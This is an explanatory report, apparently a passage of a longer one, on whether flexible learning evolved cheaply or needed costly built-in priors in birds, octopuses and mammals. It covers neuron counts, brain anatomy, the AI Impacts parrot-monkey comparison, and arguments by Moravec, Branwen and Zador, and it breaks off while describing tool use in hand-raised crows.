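# Convergent intelligence in birds, cephalopods and mammals: is general learning easy to evolve, or does it need costly built-in priors?

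## The three lineages and what is meant by a prior

Convergent intelligence is the separate evolution of flexible problem-solving in distantly related animals. The standard examples are mammals, especially apes; among birds, parrots and corvids (crows, ravens, jays and magpies); and octopuses, which are cephalopods, the group of molluscs that also includes squid and cuttlefish. Ravens plan for the future and cockatoos open booby-trapped garbage bins, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*. Octopuses escape from aquarium tanks and unscrew jar lids. The brains of these animals look very different, and researchers disagree about what that implies about how hard such learning is to evolve. The disagreement extends to artificial intelligence, where engineers want machines to learn from as little experience as animals do.

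### The family tree

The last common ancestor of two animals is the most recent species from which both descend. For mammals and birds, it was a lizard-like creature that lived about 320 million years ago. That date comes mainly from molecular clocks, which estimate when lineages split by counting differences between living animals' DNA, and use fossils of known age to set the rate at which those differences build up. Estimates from thirty recent clock studies have a median of 319 million years and range from 308.5 to 334.7 million, according to *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025).

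Long and colleagues think the mammal branch split from the reptile and bird branch earlier than the conventional date of 320 million years ago. They describe clawed footprints in a sandstone slab from Victoria, Australia, that is between 354 and 359 million years old. Claws are almost universal in the group that contains mammals, reptiles and birds, and its known earlier relatives lack them. The trackmaker was therefore probably an early member of the reptile and bird branch, in which case the split had already happened. This would move the date back by 35 to 40 million years, but the argument rests on the interpretation of a few footprints, and the conventional date is still in use.

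The last common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods is much older, and its date is much less certain. Vertebrates belong to one major branch of the bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side. Cephalopods belong to another, along with the other molluscs, insects and most worms. In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) put the vertebrates' branch at about 565 million years old and the molluscs' branch at about 562 million in one of their main analyses, so the split must be a little older. These dates depend on the assumption that bilaterians had not yet evolved when a fossil bed at Weng'an in China formed, about 587 million years ago. Carlisle and colleagues assumed this because the bed preserves microscopic fossils in fine detail but contains no definite animals.

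Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on a similar bed in Mongolia in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*. The Mongolian bed shares many species with Weng'an and preserves them equally well. It contains no definite animals, yet it formed between 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The absence of animals at Weng'an is therefore weak evidence that there were none. When Lole Durbin and colleagues used older fossil beds to set the limit, the clock gave average ages of 667 to 692 million years for the bilaterians. The earliest bilaterian fossils are about 555 to 560 million years old, and 560 million years is a reasonable minimum age for the split on either account. Nobody has a fossil of that ancestor's nervous system, so biologists have to study its living descendants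 to infer what it could learn.

Birds include two separate cases, corvids and parrots. Corvids are songbirds, part of the large order of perching birds, and parrots are the closest relatives of that order. Stiller, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity of avian evolution revealed by family-level genomes*, compared the genomes of 363 bird species. In their tree, parrots split from perching birds between the mass extinction 66 million years ago and the time of the perching birds' own common ancestor, about 51 million years ago. Older reviews often give an earlier date for the split. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, used 96 million years.

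Parrots and corvids evolved large brains for their body size in different ways. In *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020) reconstructed brain and body size across more than 2,000 living and extinct birds and their dinosaur relatives. Parrots' bodies shrank to about a sixth of the size typical of the landbirds they evolved from, while their brains shrank only to about three-fifths. Corvids' bodies grew to about five and a half times the perching-bird average and their brains to about four and a half times, where the usual scaling among perching birds would have given a brain only about three times as large. Before the two groups split, their shared ancestors had already gone through one shift towards larger brains for their body size. Parrots and corvids are therefore separate cases of a bird brain becoming very large for the body, but not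 of the bird brain itself evolving.

In the same data, relative brain size in birds peaked only when modern corvids and parrots diversified, within roughly the last 23 million years. Selection for large brains may therefore have acted for only a fraction of the 320 million years since the bird and mammal lineages split.

### Three kinds of brain

All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals most of it is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. The neocortex processes sensory information relayed by other parts of the brain and sends signals to the regions that control behaviour. For much of the twentieth century neuroanatomists thought advanced cognition required this layered structure.

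Birds have a pallium but no neocortex. Much of the pallium is the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), whose neurons lie in clusters with no obvious layers. Early anatomists wrongly concluded from this that birds act mostly by reflex. One region of the pallium, the nidopallium caudolaterale, works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex and is essential for executive functions such as holding back an impulse, as the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* explains. Bird brains are also small, though in parrots and corvids the neurons are densely packed. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Anatomists have argued since the 1960s over whether the DVR and the neocortex descend from one ancestral structure, and recent studies of cell types mostly favour separate origins.

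The octopus brain evolved from molluscan ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells. It has more than 30 lobes, fused into masses around the esophagus. Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Cephalopod Brains*, describe the vertical lobe, at the top, as one of the brain's most distinctive structures. Together with a neighbouring lobe, it forms the largest known learning and memory centre in any invertebrate. The lobes below the esophagus control more routine functions, such as breathing, feeding and movement (*Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods*).

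Most of an octopus's neurons lie outside its central brain. About three-fifths of its 500 million neurons are in the arms, and the central brain has fewer than the optic lobes, which process vision. Each arm contains a nerve cord, with a thick bundle of fibres running along it to the brain. Olson and Ragsdale (2026) compare this cord to a spinal cord in *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System*. According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, only about 30,000 fibres connect the arms, the optic lobes and the brain. The brain selects an action and starts or stops it, while circuits in the arm control the details of the movement. Comparisons of octopus learning with that of birds or mammals therefore mostly concern the small central part of a widely distributed nervous system.

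### Priors, general learning and sample efficiency

In this report, a prior is any bias a learner has before experience. It may be a pattern of wiring, an innate preference, a drive such as hunger or curiosity, or a readiness to learn some things faster than others. The term comes from statistics, where a prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data.

A newly hatched chick, for example, learns within hours to recognise its mother and follow her. It hatches with a tendency to approach a conspicuous moving object and to become attached to the one it sees most in its first days, rather than with a picture of its mother in its head. On a farm or in a forest that object is nearly always the hen, so the chick needs very little experience to identify her correctly, but in an incubator room the chick may become attached to a person's boots instead.

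A rat in a laboratory maze makes some wrong turns, then learns to go straight to the food. Evolution could not have prepared it for that maze in detail, because none of its ancestors ever ran it. This is closer to general learning, learning that works on problems unlike those that selection shaped the lineage to solve. The rat still has priors. It is hungry, explores and keeps track of where it is, and its ancestors lived in burrows, which are somewhat like mazes. General learning is therefore a matter of degree, and a good test of it uses a task with no close counterpart in the animal's natural life.

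Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A rat that masters a maze in ten runs is more sample-efficient than one that needs fifty. Priors can improve sample efficiency by reducing the number of answers a learner has to consider. Suppose a learner starts with N possible answers, all equally likely, and each observation settles one yes-or-no question. An observation can at best halve the number of candidates, so the learner needs on average at least log₂ N observations, or ten for 1,024 candidates. If a prior has already ruled out all but 16, four are enough. But a learner that has ruled out the true answer will never find it. Real priors usually make an answer less likely without excluding it, so a learner with a wrong prior needs extra experience to correct it.

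### How specific a prior is and how much it cost

This debate often conflates two questions about priors. One is about prior specificity, meaning how narrowly the priors must fit a particular body, niche or task for learning to be efficient. The chick's attachment to moving objects suits a young bird with a parent nearby but would be of little use to a newly hatched octopus, which has no parent nearby. The expectation that a cause comes shortly before its effect suits almost any animal anywhere. Specificity also differs from strength, because a broad expectation like this one can rule out many wrong answers.

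The other question is how much search natural selection needed to arrive at a design or a prior, counted in generations, population size, and trial and error. A specific prior can take little search. For example, a single mutation in a taste receptor can be enough to make an animal refuse one kind of plant, and if the plant is poisonous, the mutation may spread quickly. Broad priors can take much more. The ability to connect a reward with the earlier action that produced it would help in any habitat, but it may require a trace of recent actions, a signal that a reward has arrived, and a way for that signal to change the right connections. If none of these is much use without the others, selection could take a very long time to assemble them.

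We therefore can't tell how hard learning was to evolve in a species from its many narrow instincts or its flexible behaviour. That requires other evidence, such as how quickly animals respond to selection or how many times a trait has evolved independently.

### Convergence, homology and deep homology

Independent origins are hard to count because species can share a trait either by inheriting it from a common ancestor (homology) or by evolving it separately (convergence). The eye is the classic example. Humans and crows both inherited camera eyes, in which a single lens projects an image onto a retina, from early vertebrates. Octopuses and squid also have camera eyes, but theirs evolved separately. One sign of this is that vertebrate nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a blind spot, while octopus nerve fibres leave from the back, so there is no blind spot.

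Yet the two kinds of eye also share some old components. Both detect light with opsins, a family of proteins older than the split between vertebrates and molluscs, although the two lineages rely on different branches of the family. Shigeno and colleagues report that PAX6, a gene that helps direct eye development, is active in the developing eyes of both squid and vertebrate embryos. Biologists use the term deep homology for separately evolved structures that develop with the same inherited genes or cell types. Deep homology does not imply that the ancestor had the finished organ. PAX6 is also active in the front of the developing brain in both groups, so the gene alone is weak evidence of what kind of eye the ancestor had, if it had one.

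Vertebrates and cephalopods evolved camera eyes separately, but both started with opsins and PAX6. The separate origins therefore suggest that a camera eye is easy to evolve once those are in place. They are not evidence of how hard it was to evolve the first opsin.

Learning raises the same difficulty. Miller and colleagues attribute the similar scores of corvids, parrots and primates on many cognitive tests to convergence under similar social and ecological pressures. Similar scores alone don't establish convergence, because inherited machinery could also produce them. In *Time in mind*, Pendleton and Clayton (2026) review memory and planning in animals including corvids and cephalopods. They think convergence is likely for parts of these abilities but regard the exact evolutionary paths as open.

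### The three positions

The many-routes view holds that general learning needs only a few broad priors, which evolution can find with little search in brains of many different designs. The costly-priors view holds that efficient learning depends on a large stock of priors fitted to a particular body and way of life, and that each lineage had to evolve its own through long selection. The inheritance view holds that the part that was hard to evolve arose once, before the lineages separated, and that birds, mammals and octopuses each enlarged or rearranged it, which was much easier. The usual candidate for that part is associative learning, by which an animal learns which cues and actions predict reward or harm.

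The many-routes and costly-priors views differ on how specific the priors are, as well as on how hard they were to evolve. The inheritance view is compatible with either broad or narrow priors. It differs mainly in placing the difficult evolution earlier, in an ancestor that lived at least 560 million years ago if octopuses inherited the priors too. To choose among the three views, we would need to know how much that ancestor could already learn, and how much of the machinery in the neocortex, the bird pallium and the vertical lobe is new. We would also need to know whether crows and octopuses learn in a general way or have a collection of specialised skills that looks general, and how many generations of selection it takes to make an animal learn better.

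## The case that general learning can be reached by many cheap routes

On the many-routes view, crows and monkeys can both solve new problems because both have enough neurons, and the arrangement of those neurons makes little difference. Suppose that neurons adjust their connections by some ordinary learning rule, such as strengthening whichever connections were active just before a reward. If most reasonable layouts of such neurons can learn a wide range of things, general learning can evolve in many different kinds of brain. Once a workable rule and a few broad priors have evolved, natural selection can favor more neurons wherever the benefit of better learning outweighs the energy they use. Ability should then rise with the number of neurons, and animals with equal numbers should do about equally well whether their neurons lie in layers or in clusters.

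### Moravec's argument from convergence

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He argued that vertebrates and molluscs evolved intelligence separately, from a common ancestor something like a hydra, a tiny water animal with a simple net of nerves. He described a film of an octopus faced with a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probed the bowl and went back to its den several times before it gripped the bowl with three arms and the cork with another, and pulled. His other main case was birds. He wrote that crows can recognise up to seven items without counting, against three or four for people, and that most birds beat every mammal except the higher primates at reversal learning, in which the experimenter switches which choice brings the reward.

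Moravec thought that animals with near-human intelligence shared one simple feature, a nervous system of about a hundred billion neurons. He estimated that vision with images took about a billion neurons, and the quick but stereotyped behaviour of a bee about a million. He concluded that intelligence was easier to build than people assumed. He compared the computers of the 1970s to early aircraft with weak engines, writing that "with enough power anything will fly." In his view, those computers fell short mainly because they were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow.

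Moravec also explained how evolution could find such brains without an impossibly long search. The number of trials needed to test every combination of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. Twenty parts with two options each give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A search that first perfects four groups of five parts needs only 4 × 2⁵ = 128 trials, plus a few more to find a good way of joining the groups. The result is clumsier than the best possible design but is found far sooner, and Moravec thought evolution had built cells, organs and animals in this way. This method works only if each group is useful by itself, so the argument applies to learning only if each of its components was useful on its own.

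John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, read an earlier version and disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times more processing power. He argued that evolution cannot reach every possible design, so animals' use of neural nets is a poor argument for building them. He added that most of the two billion years of evolution had apparently gone into the lower levels, perhaps into single cells. That could mean that clever brains were a small step from simpler animals, or that the long early period produced whatever made the step small.

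Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough but that the field lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" worth of theoretical breakthroughs. The many-routes and costly-priors views disagree about a similar question, whether general learning needed rare breakthroughs to evolve. Moravec had little evidence to settle it. His evidence on octopuses and elephants was mostly anecdotal, and he had no reliable neuron counts for the animals he compared.

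### Neuron counts in birds, mammals and reptiles

Anatomists used to estimate neuron numbers from thin slices of tissue, which was very slow and error-prone for a whole brain, according to Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates*. A newer method, the isotropic fractionator, dissolves the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei. Researchers stain the neurons' nuclei, count them in a few small samples and use those counts to estimate the total.

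Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, used this method on parrots and songbirds and found on average twice as many neurons as in primate brains of the same mass. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, reports about four times as many as in rodents. Across the 28 species, counts ranged from 136 million to 2.17 billion neurons in songbirds and from 227 million to 3.14 billion in parrots. Lewis describes these as forebrain neurons, but the highest figure matches other sources' total for a macaw's whole brain. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. The commentary *Bird brains* suggests that the need to stay light enough to fly favoured small, tightly packed neurons.

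These counts help explain how such small brains can produce such flexible behaviour. They don't fit Moravec's scale, though, because the cleverest birds have a few billion neurons rather than a hundred billion.

Bird neurons also use little energy. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) describes a study in which Kaya von Eugen and colleagues tracked labelled glucose through the brains of ten pigeons and took blood samples to calculate how much each gram of tissue consumed. They then divided by the number of neurons per gram from the 2016 counts. A pigeon neuron used about a third as much energy as the average mammalian neuron. The team didn't scan crows or parrots, so applying this figure to the cleverest birds is an extrapolation. Low energy use makes it easier for selection to enlarge a brain that already learns, but it doesn't show how long such a brain took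 to evolve.

Daniel Sol, Louis Lefebvre and colleagues tested whether birds with more neurons behave more flexibly, in a study described in the University of Barcelona's *Quantification of neuron numbers in over hundred avian species*. They assembled neuron counts for 111 species and compared them with a database of more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating a new food or feeding in a new way. Because birds that are watched more often generate more such reports, the team adjusted for how much research each species had attracted. Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, even after the team adjusted for body mass. Neuron numbers in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition, were a poorer predictor. The study is good evidence that more neurons help within the bird brain's layout, but because it sampled only birds, it cannot show whether a different layout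 would do as well.

*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compared 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same weight. A 3.9-kilogram Asian water monitor has 78 million, slightly fewer than a 168-gram hamster. The study found only four major jumps in how neuron numbers scale in more than 300 million years of evolution: in the first birds, the first mammals, the core landbirds (a group that includes hawks, owls, parrots and songbirds), and the monkeys and apes. Core landbirds and the monkeys and apes now have the same relationship between brain mass and neuron number, although their brains are laid out differently.

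That shared relationship fits the view that layout matters little, but the rarity of the jumps is harder to reconcile with it. If extra neurons are useful and easy to add, they should have appeared more often. Kverková and colleagues suggest that most lineages lacked the energy to support them. Neurons use energy even at rest, and a reptile that survives by saving energy can't sustain many. A warm-blooded animal already uses so much energy that extra neurons raise its total use by a smaller percentage. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with a low metabolic rate, fits this explanation because the neurons in its forebrain are about as sparse as a reptile's.

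If they are right, energy was scarcer than good brain designs, which supports the view that many routes lead to general learning. But they also infer from the small number of jumps that strong constraints govern how brains scale, and a constraint on design would weaken that view. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether the limit was energy or design. The counts do show that crows and parrots did not evolve dense neuron packing independently, since both inherited it from the early landbirds.

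### Monkeys and parrots with matched neuron numbers

A direct test of whether neuron number or brain layout matters more needs animals with similar numbers of neurons and different layouts. *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attempted such a test with two monkey species and two parrot species. The squirrel monkey has about 3.2 billion neurons and the blue-and-yellow macaw about 3.1 billion, while the owl monkey has about 1.5 billion and the grey parrot about 1.6 billion. If the neocortex were a much better design, both monkeys should seem cleverer than the parrots. The squirrel monkey and macaw should seem cleverest if number mattered most. Birds were a useful comparison because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had argued, humans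 would find intelligence in their own ancestry however hard it was to evolve.

For the study, Tegan McCaslin collected published observations of each animal and its close relatives in the wild. She wrote summaries that hid, as far as possible, whether the animal was a bird or a primate, and asked people to rate the behaviour for "cognitive complexity". The 83 raters were 77 online workers who had shown they understood the task and a panel of six that included McCaslin. The panel, which saw a longer version with more categories, rated the squirrel monkey highest, closely followed by the macaw, and the owl monkey lowest.

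The online workers' ratings are more detailed. The table shows differences between their average scores. The pilot survey used a ten-point scale.

| Comparison | Tool use | Navigation and shelter | Social behaviour | Care of young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey minus macaw | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | 3.7 | −0.5 | 0.6 | no data |
| Macaw minus grey parrot | 3.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
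| Owl monkey minus grey parrot | neither had any | 1.0 | −0.9 | no data |

Monkeys scored higher on navigation and parrots somewhat higher on social behaviour, but neither did better overall. When AI Impacts weighted each category by how much evidence of intelligence the raters thought it contained, the animals with more neurons scored higher, but almost all of that lead came from tool use. In the other categories, none of the differences between a large-brained animal and its smaller-brained relative was statistically significant, and some favoured the smaller-brained relative.

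The tool-use result depends heavily on what field biologists recorded. McCaslin found no reports of tool use by wild owl monkeys or grey parrots, and scored tool use as absent in both. But grey parrots use tools in captivity, and both species are warier of unfamiliar objects than the other two, so they may have had fewer occasions to try. Squirrel monkeys had also been studied more than the other three species.

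Another weakness was the raters, who were not experts and read short summaries of scattered reports. Nobody checked their scores against animals whose abilities are better known. AI Impacts defended the method by citing a study in which strangers watched a short video of someone reading a script aloud and guessed the reader's intelligence. Their guesses correlated at 0.38 with the reader's test score. But people have far more practice judging other people than judging macaws. Raters may also give tool use too much credit because it looks human, even though some simple animals use tools by instinct, without learning.

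The study is therefore modest evidence against a large advantage for the neocortex, and much weaker evidence that birds and primates are equal neuron for neuron. In *Primates vs birds*, McCaslin (2019) conceded that it was no "knock-down argument" for a large range of workable designs, but she saw a pattern of evolution gaining a lot from "just throwing more neurons at the problem".

### Branwen's use of bird brains

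People seem to learn from far less data than artificial neural networks do. One possible explanation is that evolution tuned the human brain into a near-perfect architecture that engineers have yet to discover. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, calls this "architecture magic" and doubts it in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026). Ravens and parrots come close to chimpanzees in behaviour with brains that are smaller and use less energy, which Branwen would not expect if evolution had tuned primate brains uniquely well.

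Branwen offers other reasons for doubt. The human brain looks much like an enlarged primate brain, and biologists have found no great innovation that sets it apart. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, but none clearly beats backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks. Branwen also questions whether evolution supplied informative priors. Some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to crawl. In Branwen's judgement, evolutionary psychologists who expected the brain to contain many specialised modules have failed completely.

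The essay also suggests that extra neurons might partly substitute for priors. Larger artificial networks generally improve more from each example than smaller ones do. If brains behave the same way, evolution could increase sample efficiency by adding neurons, without producing a new bias for each kind of problem. Research on birds gives this some support. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes a proposal, from a comparison of apes, corvids and pigeons, that surplus neurons may make learning faster and more flexible. *Neurons And Intelligence*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, extended the idea to machines, suggesting that if an AI system did the same thing as an animal brain, its abilities might rise roughly in line with computing power.

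Branwen argues that general learning "is not that hard to evolve" but is rarely worth having, which would explain why most animals get by with much less of it. Association, imitation and hard-wired behaviour need fewer resources and are enough for most ways of life. A large brain that learns slowly through a long childhood benefits an animal only if it keeps facing problems that are worth solving and predictable, but not too predictable. This resembles Kverková and colleagues' argument about the energy needed to run a brain, but it also includes the demands of a long childhood.

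Bird intelligence is strong evidence against the claim that the human brain is uniquely good. It is weaker evidence against the claim that every efficient brain needs careful tuning, because bird brains have been under selection for as long as mammal brains. A raven's efficiency may be the product of its own 320 million years of tuning. The fact that human babies are slow to crawl suggests that humans lack one narrow prior, for walking at birth, but it doesn't show how many broad priors they have.

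### Elephants, whales and the cerebellum

If intelligence depends on the number of neurons, it also matters where they are in the brain. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory found about 257 billion neurons in the African elephant brain it examined, three times the human total of 86 billion. About 98 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex had fewer than 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. Lefebvre makes the same point in the University of Barcelona account, noting that the elephant's brain is larger but the human brain has more neurons in the pallium.

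Counting only the pallium therefore puts humans back above elephants. But if we change which neurons we count whenever an animal doesn't fit, the theory can explain anything, and some whales don't fit the new count either. By one estimate, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Pilot whales might be cleverer than anyone has noticed, or their neurons might do less. Slate Star Codex treats them as an exception that could still mean humanity is safe from its machines.

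In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens did about as well as great apes on a set of tests. Ravens are songbirds, and no songbird in the 2016 counts had more than 2.17 billion neurons. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, which gives those apes nearly 30 billion. If the tests measure ability fairly, ravens match great apes with less than a tenth of the neurons. This supports doubts that the neocortex is special, but it counts against the idea that neuron number is what matters. Either the tests miss much of what apes can do, or the raven's brain gets more from each neuron.

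The cerebellum complicates the AI Impacts comparison too, because that comparison matched animals on neurons in the whole brain. Most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, whereas parrots have about 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum (Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2018, *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*). That would put about three-fifths of the macaw's neurons in its pallium, and well under half of the squirrel monkey's. If intelligence depends mostly on pallial neurons, the macaw needed more of them to get about the same rating, and the monkey's layout may be somewhat better per pallial neuron after all.

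The cerebellum matters too, because it accounts for most of the extra neurons that separate birds and mammals from reptiles. Birds have about 45 times as many cerebellar neurons as a reptile of the same weight, and mammals about 69 times as many. In the forebrain, the ratios are about 17 for birds and 9 for mammals. In the study by Sol and colleagues, cerebellar neurons also predicted innovation, though less well than pallial ones. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues found that parrots have a greatly enlarged relay between the forebrain and cerebellum, which does a similar job to one in primates. Parrots evolved particular wiring as well as more neurons, which the simplest version of the many-routes view does not predict.

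Body size is another confounder. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) calculates that body mass explains 78 to 82 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, and about 90 percent among primates. Large mammals tend to live longer and have fewer young, and both traits could favour learning for reasons unrelated to neuron number. Sol and colleagues adjusted for body mass, which deals with part of this problem in birds. Nobody has an equally good comparison across birds and mammals.

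### From layout to priors

Even if layout matters little, the priors needed for general learning could still be hard to evolve. Two brains can arrange their neurons differently, one in layers and the other in clusters, and still share many of the biases that make learning efficient. Counting neurons also doesn't reveal drives, reward signals or the rules by which connections change.

Neuron number may look decisive only because the other ingredients hardly vary. If a hundred computers all ran the same chess program, the faster machines would win more games, and speed would explain nearly all the variation in results, but this wouldn't show how long the program took to write. The same could be true of birds and mammals. They inherited the same basic spinal cord, hindbrain and midbrain, and probably the basal ganglia, which help to select actions and learn from reward. The *NSF Workshop Report*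 on animal intelligence describes the crow's brain as very different from a mammal's but built on very similar circuit concepts. If the shared parts were the ones that were hard to evolve, ability would follow neuron number in every study above, even though general learning had been very hard to evolve.

Convergence also puts only a loose limit on how much evolutionary search general learning requires. Birds and mammals each had hundreds of millions of years and enormous populations in which a good design could evolve. Two successes are unlikely to be a freak accident, but each could still have taken a long and extensive search. The argument would be stronger if many lineages had become flexible learners soon after they could support enough neurons.

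AI Impacts anticipated the objection about shared parts and answered it with the octopus, which has no spinal cord and none of the brain structures that birds and mammals have in common. This is the best reply available to supporters of the many-routes view, but so far it rests on much weaker evidence than the comparison of birds with primates. An octopus has no obvious match among birds or monkeys because so few of its neurons are in its central brain. It could also still have inherited the cells, signalling molecules and learning rules from which vertebrate brain structures are made, even though it lacks the structures themselves.

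## The case that each lineage needed its own long search for priors

Most young animals have little time to learn before their lives depend on what they can do. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and squirrels leap between trees when they are only a few months old. Supporters of the costly-priors view infer that most of each ability comes from natural selection, which narrows what the young animal still has to learn. A squirrel's priors about branches would not help a spider. If priors for problem-solving are also specific to each lineage, crows and octopuses each learn quickly because of a long history of selection that the other did not share.

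### Zador's argument from innate wiring

Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring encoded in the genome, not from clever learning rules. He compares children with a network that engineers trained to answer questions about pictures, using more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second for almost four months to get as many. Some researchers conclude that children rely on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled experience. Zador accepts that this may play a part. But many animals function well after about 12 days of life, or even little more than one, and he doubts that even the cleverest unsupervised rule could learn enough in that time.

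One of his examples is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by a mother of another species grow up to dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents.

Zador also explains why selection would favour such priors. Suppose one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If the two are equal as adults, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month and it can breed sooner. Learning is worthwhile when the world changes too quickly for the genome to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. Innate wiring and learning often work together. A rat pup forms a map of space in its brain the first time it explores outside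 the nest, so it has an innate capacity to make maps from experience.

Some prior is unavoidable for mathematical reasons too. A fourth-degree polynomial can fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and then continue to 42 or any other number, because four points cannot fix its five adjustable numbers. Most people expect 10, but only a preference for simpler curves gives that answer. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning method does badly on some kind of data. The theorem does not imply that priors must be narrow, though. A preference for simple curves is very broad and would help wherever the world's regularities are simple.

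Zador then asks how a genome could store so much innate wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and listing them all would take only about seven kilobytes. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in all. Specifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is several hundred thousand times too few. The genome must therefore hold compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck.

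The bottleneck makes a very large number of narrow priors less plausible, at least in big brains. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may favour generic rules that work for many tasks, and notes that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring. His argument is therefore strong evidence that animals have innate priors, but weaker evidence that each lineage needed a large set of its own.

### Associations that animals learn easily or hardly at all

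In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists assumed that an animal could learn to link almost any signal with any reward or punishment. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this assumption on rats. The rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. Some rats then received a shock to the feet, while others became ill from radiation or a drug. Garcia and Koelling later tested the flavour separately from the flash and click. The rats that had fallen ill avoided the flavour but mostly ignored the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

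A rat is thus ready to connect illness with tastes, and pain with sights or sounds. Because of this readiness, it can learn to avoid a food after a single bout of illness, even if the illness begins hours after the meal.

Species differ in which cues they learn to associate with illness. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour, and then made them ill. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water, while the quail avoided blue water even more than sour. Quail find their food by sight, whereas rats depend more on smell and taste, so each bias suits the animal's way of feeding, as the costly-priors view predicts. But both species may follow the same rule of blaming whichever feature they normally use to choose food. In that case, evolution had to produce the rule only once and then adjust how much weight each sense received.

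Priors can also disrupt what an animal has already learned. Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertisements, and in 1961 they described how some of their best-trained animals stopped performing correctly. A raccoon learned to drop a coin into a box for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box and out again, as raccoons do with prey in water. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank began, after some weeks, to drop them and push them along the ground with their snouts. These behaviors delayed the animals' food, so reward alone can't explain the change. The Brelands called this change instinctive drift.

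All these experiments concern food and danger, where a mistake can kill and selection acts on every generation. They show that animals don't learn everything equally well, but they are weaker evidence about how an animal approaches a puzzle that none of its ancestors faced.

### Tool use in hand-raised crows

New Caledonian crows use sticks and strips of leaf to pull insect larvae out of wood. In *Development of tool use in New Caledonian crows*, Kenward, Rutz and colleagues (2006) describe how four hand-raised crows developed tool use. Their aviaries had loose twigs and holes containing meat, most of it out of reach without a tool. Two of the crows regularly watched a person fetch meat with a twig, while the other two never saw anyone use a tool. All four began to get food with twigs at similar ages, a result the team first reported in 2005. One of the untutored crows also cut working tools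 from pandanus leaves, which wild crows use, on the first day it had access to them.

The crows made tool-like movements before those movements had produced food. This suggests that they inherited particular movements and not only a habit of handling objects, because movements shaped by food rewards should have become common only after they were rewarded. In the second week after they began to climb out of the nest, the crows were already rubbing objects against surfaces and making other incomplete versions of the adult movements. For example, a crow would hold a twig as if to probe a hole and move it back and forth against the side of a perch. The crows began to push objects into holes in the fourth week.

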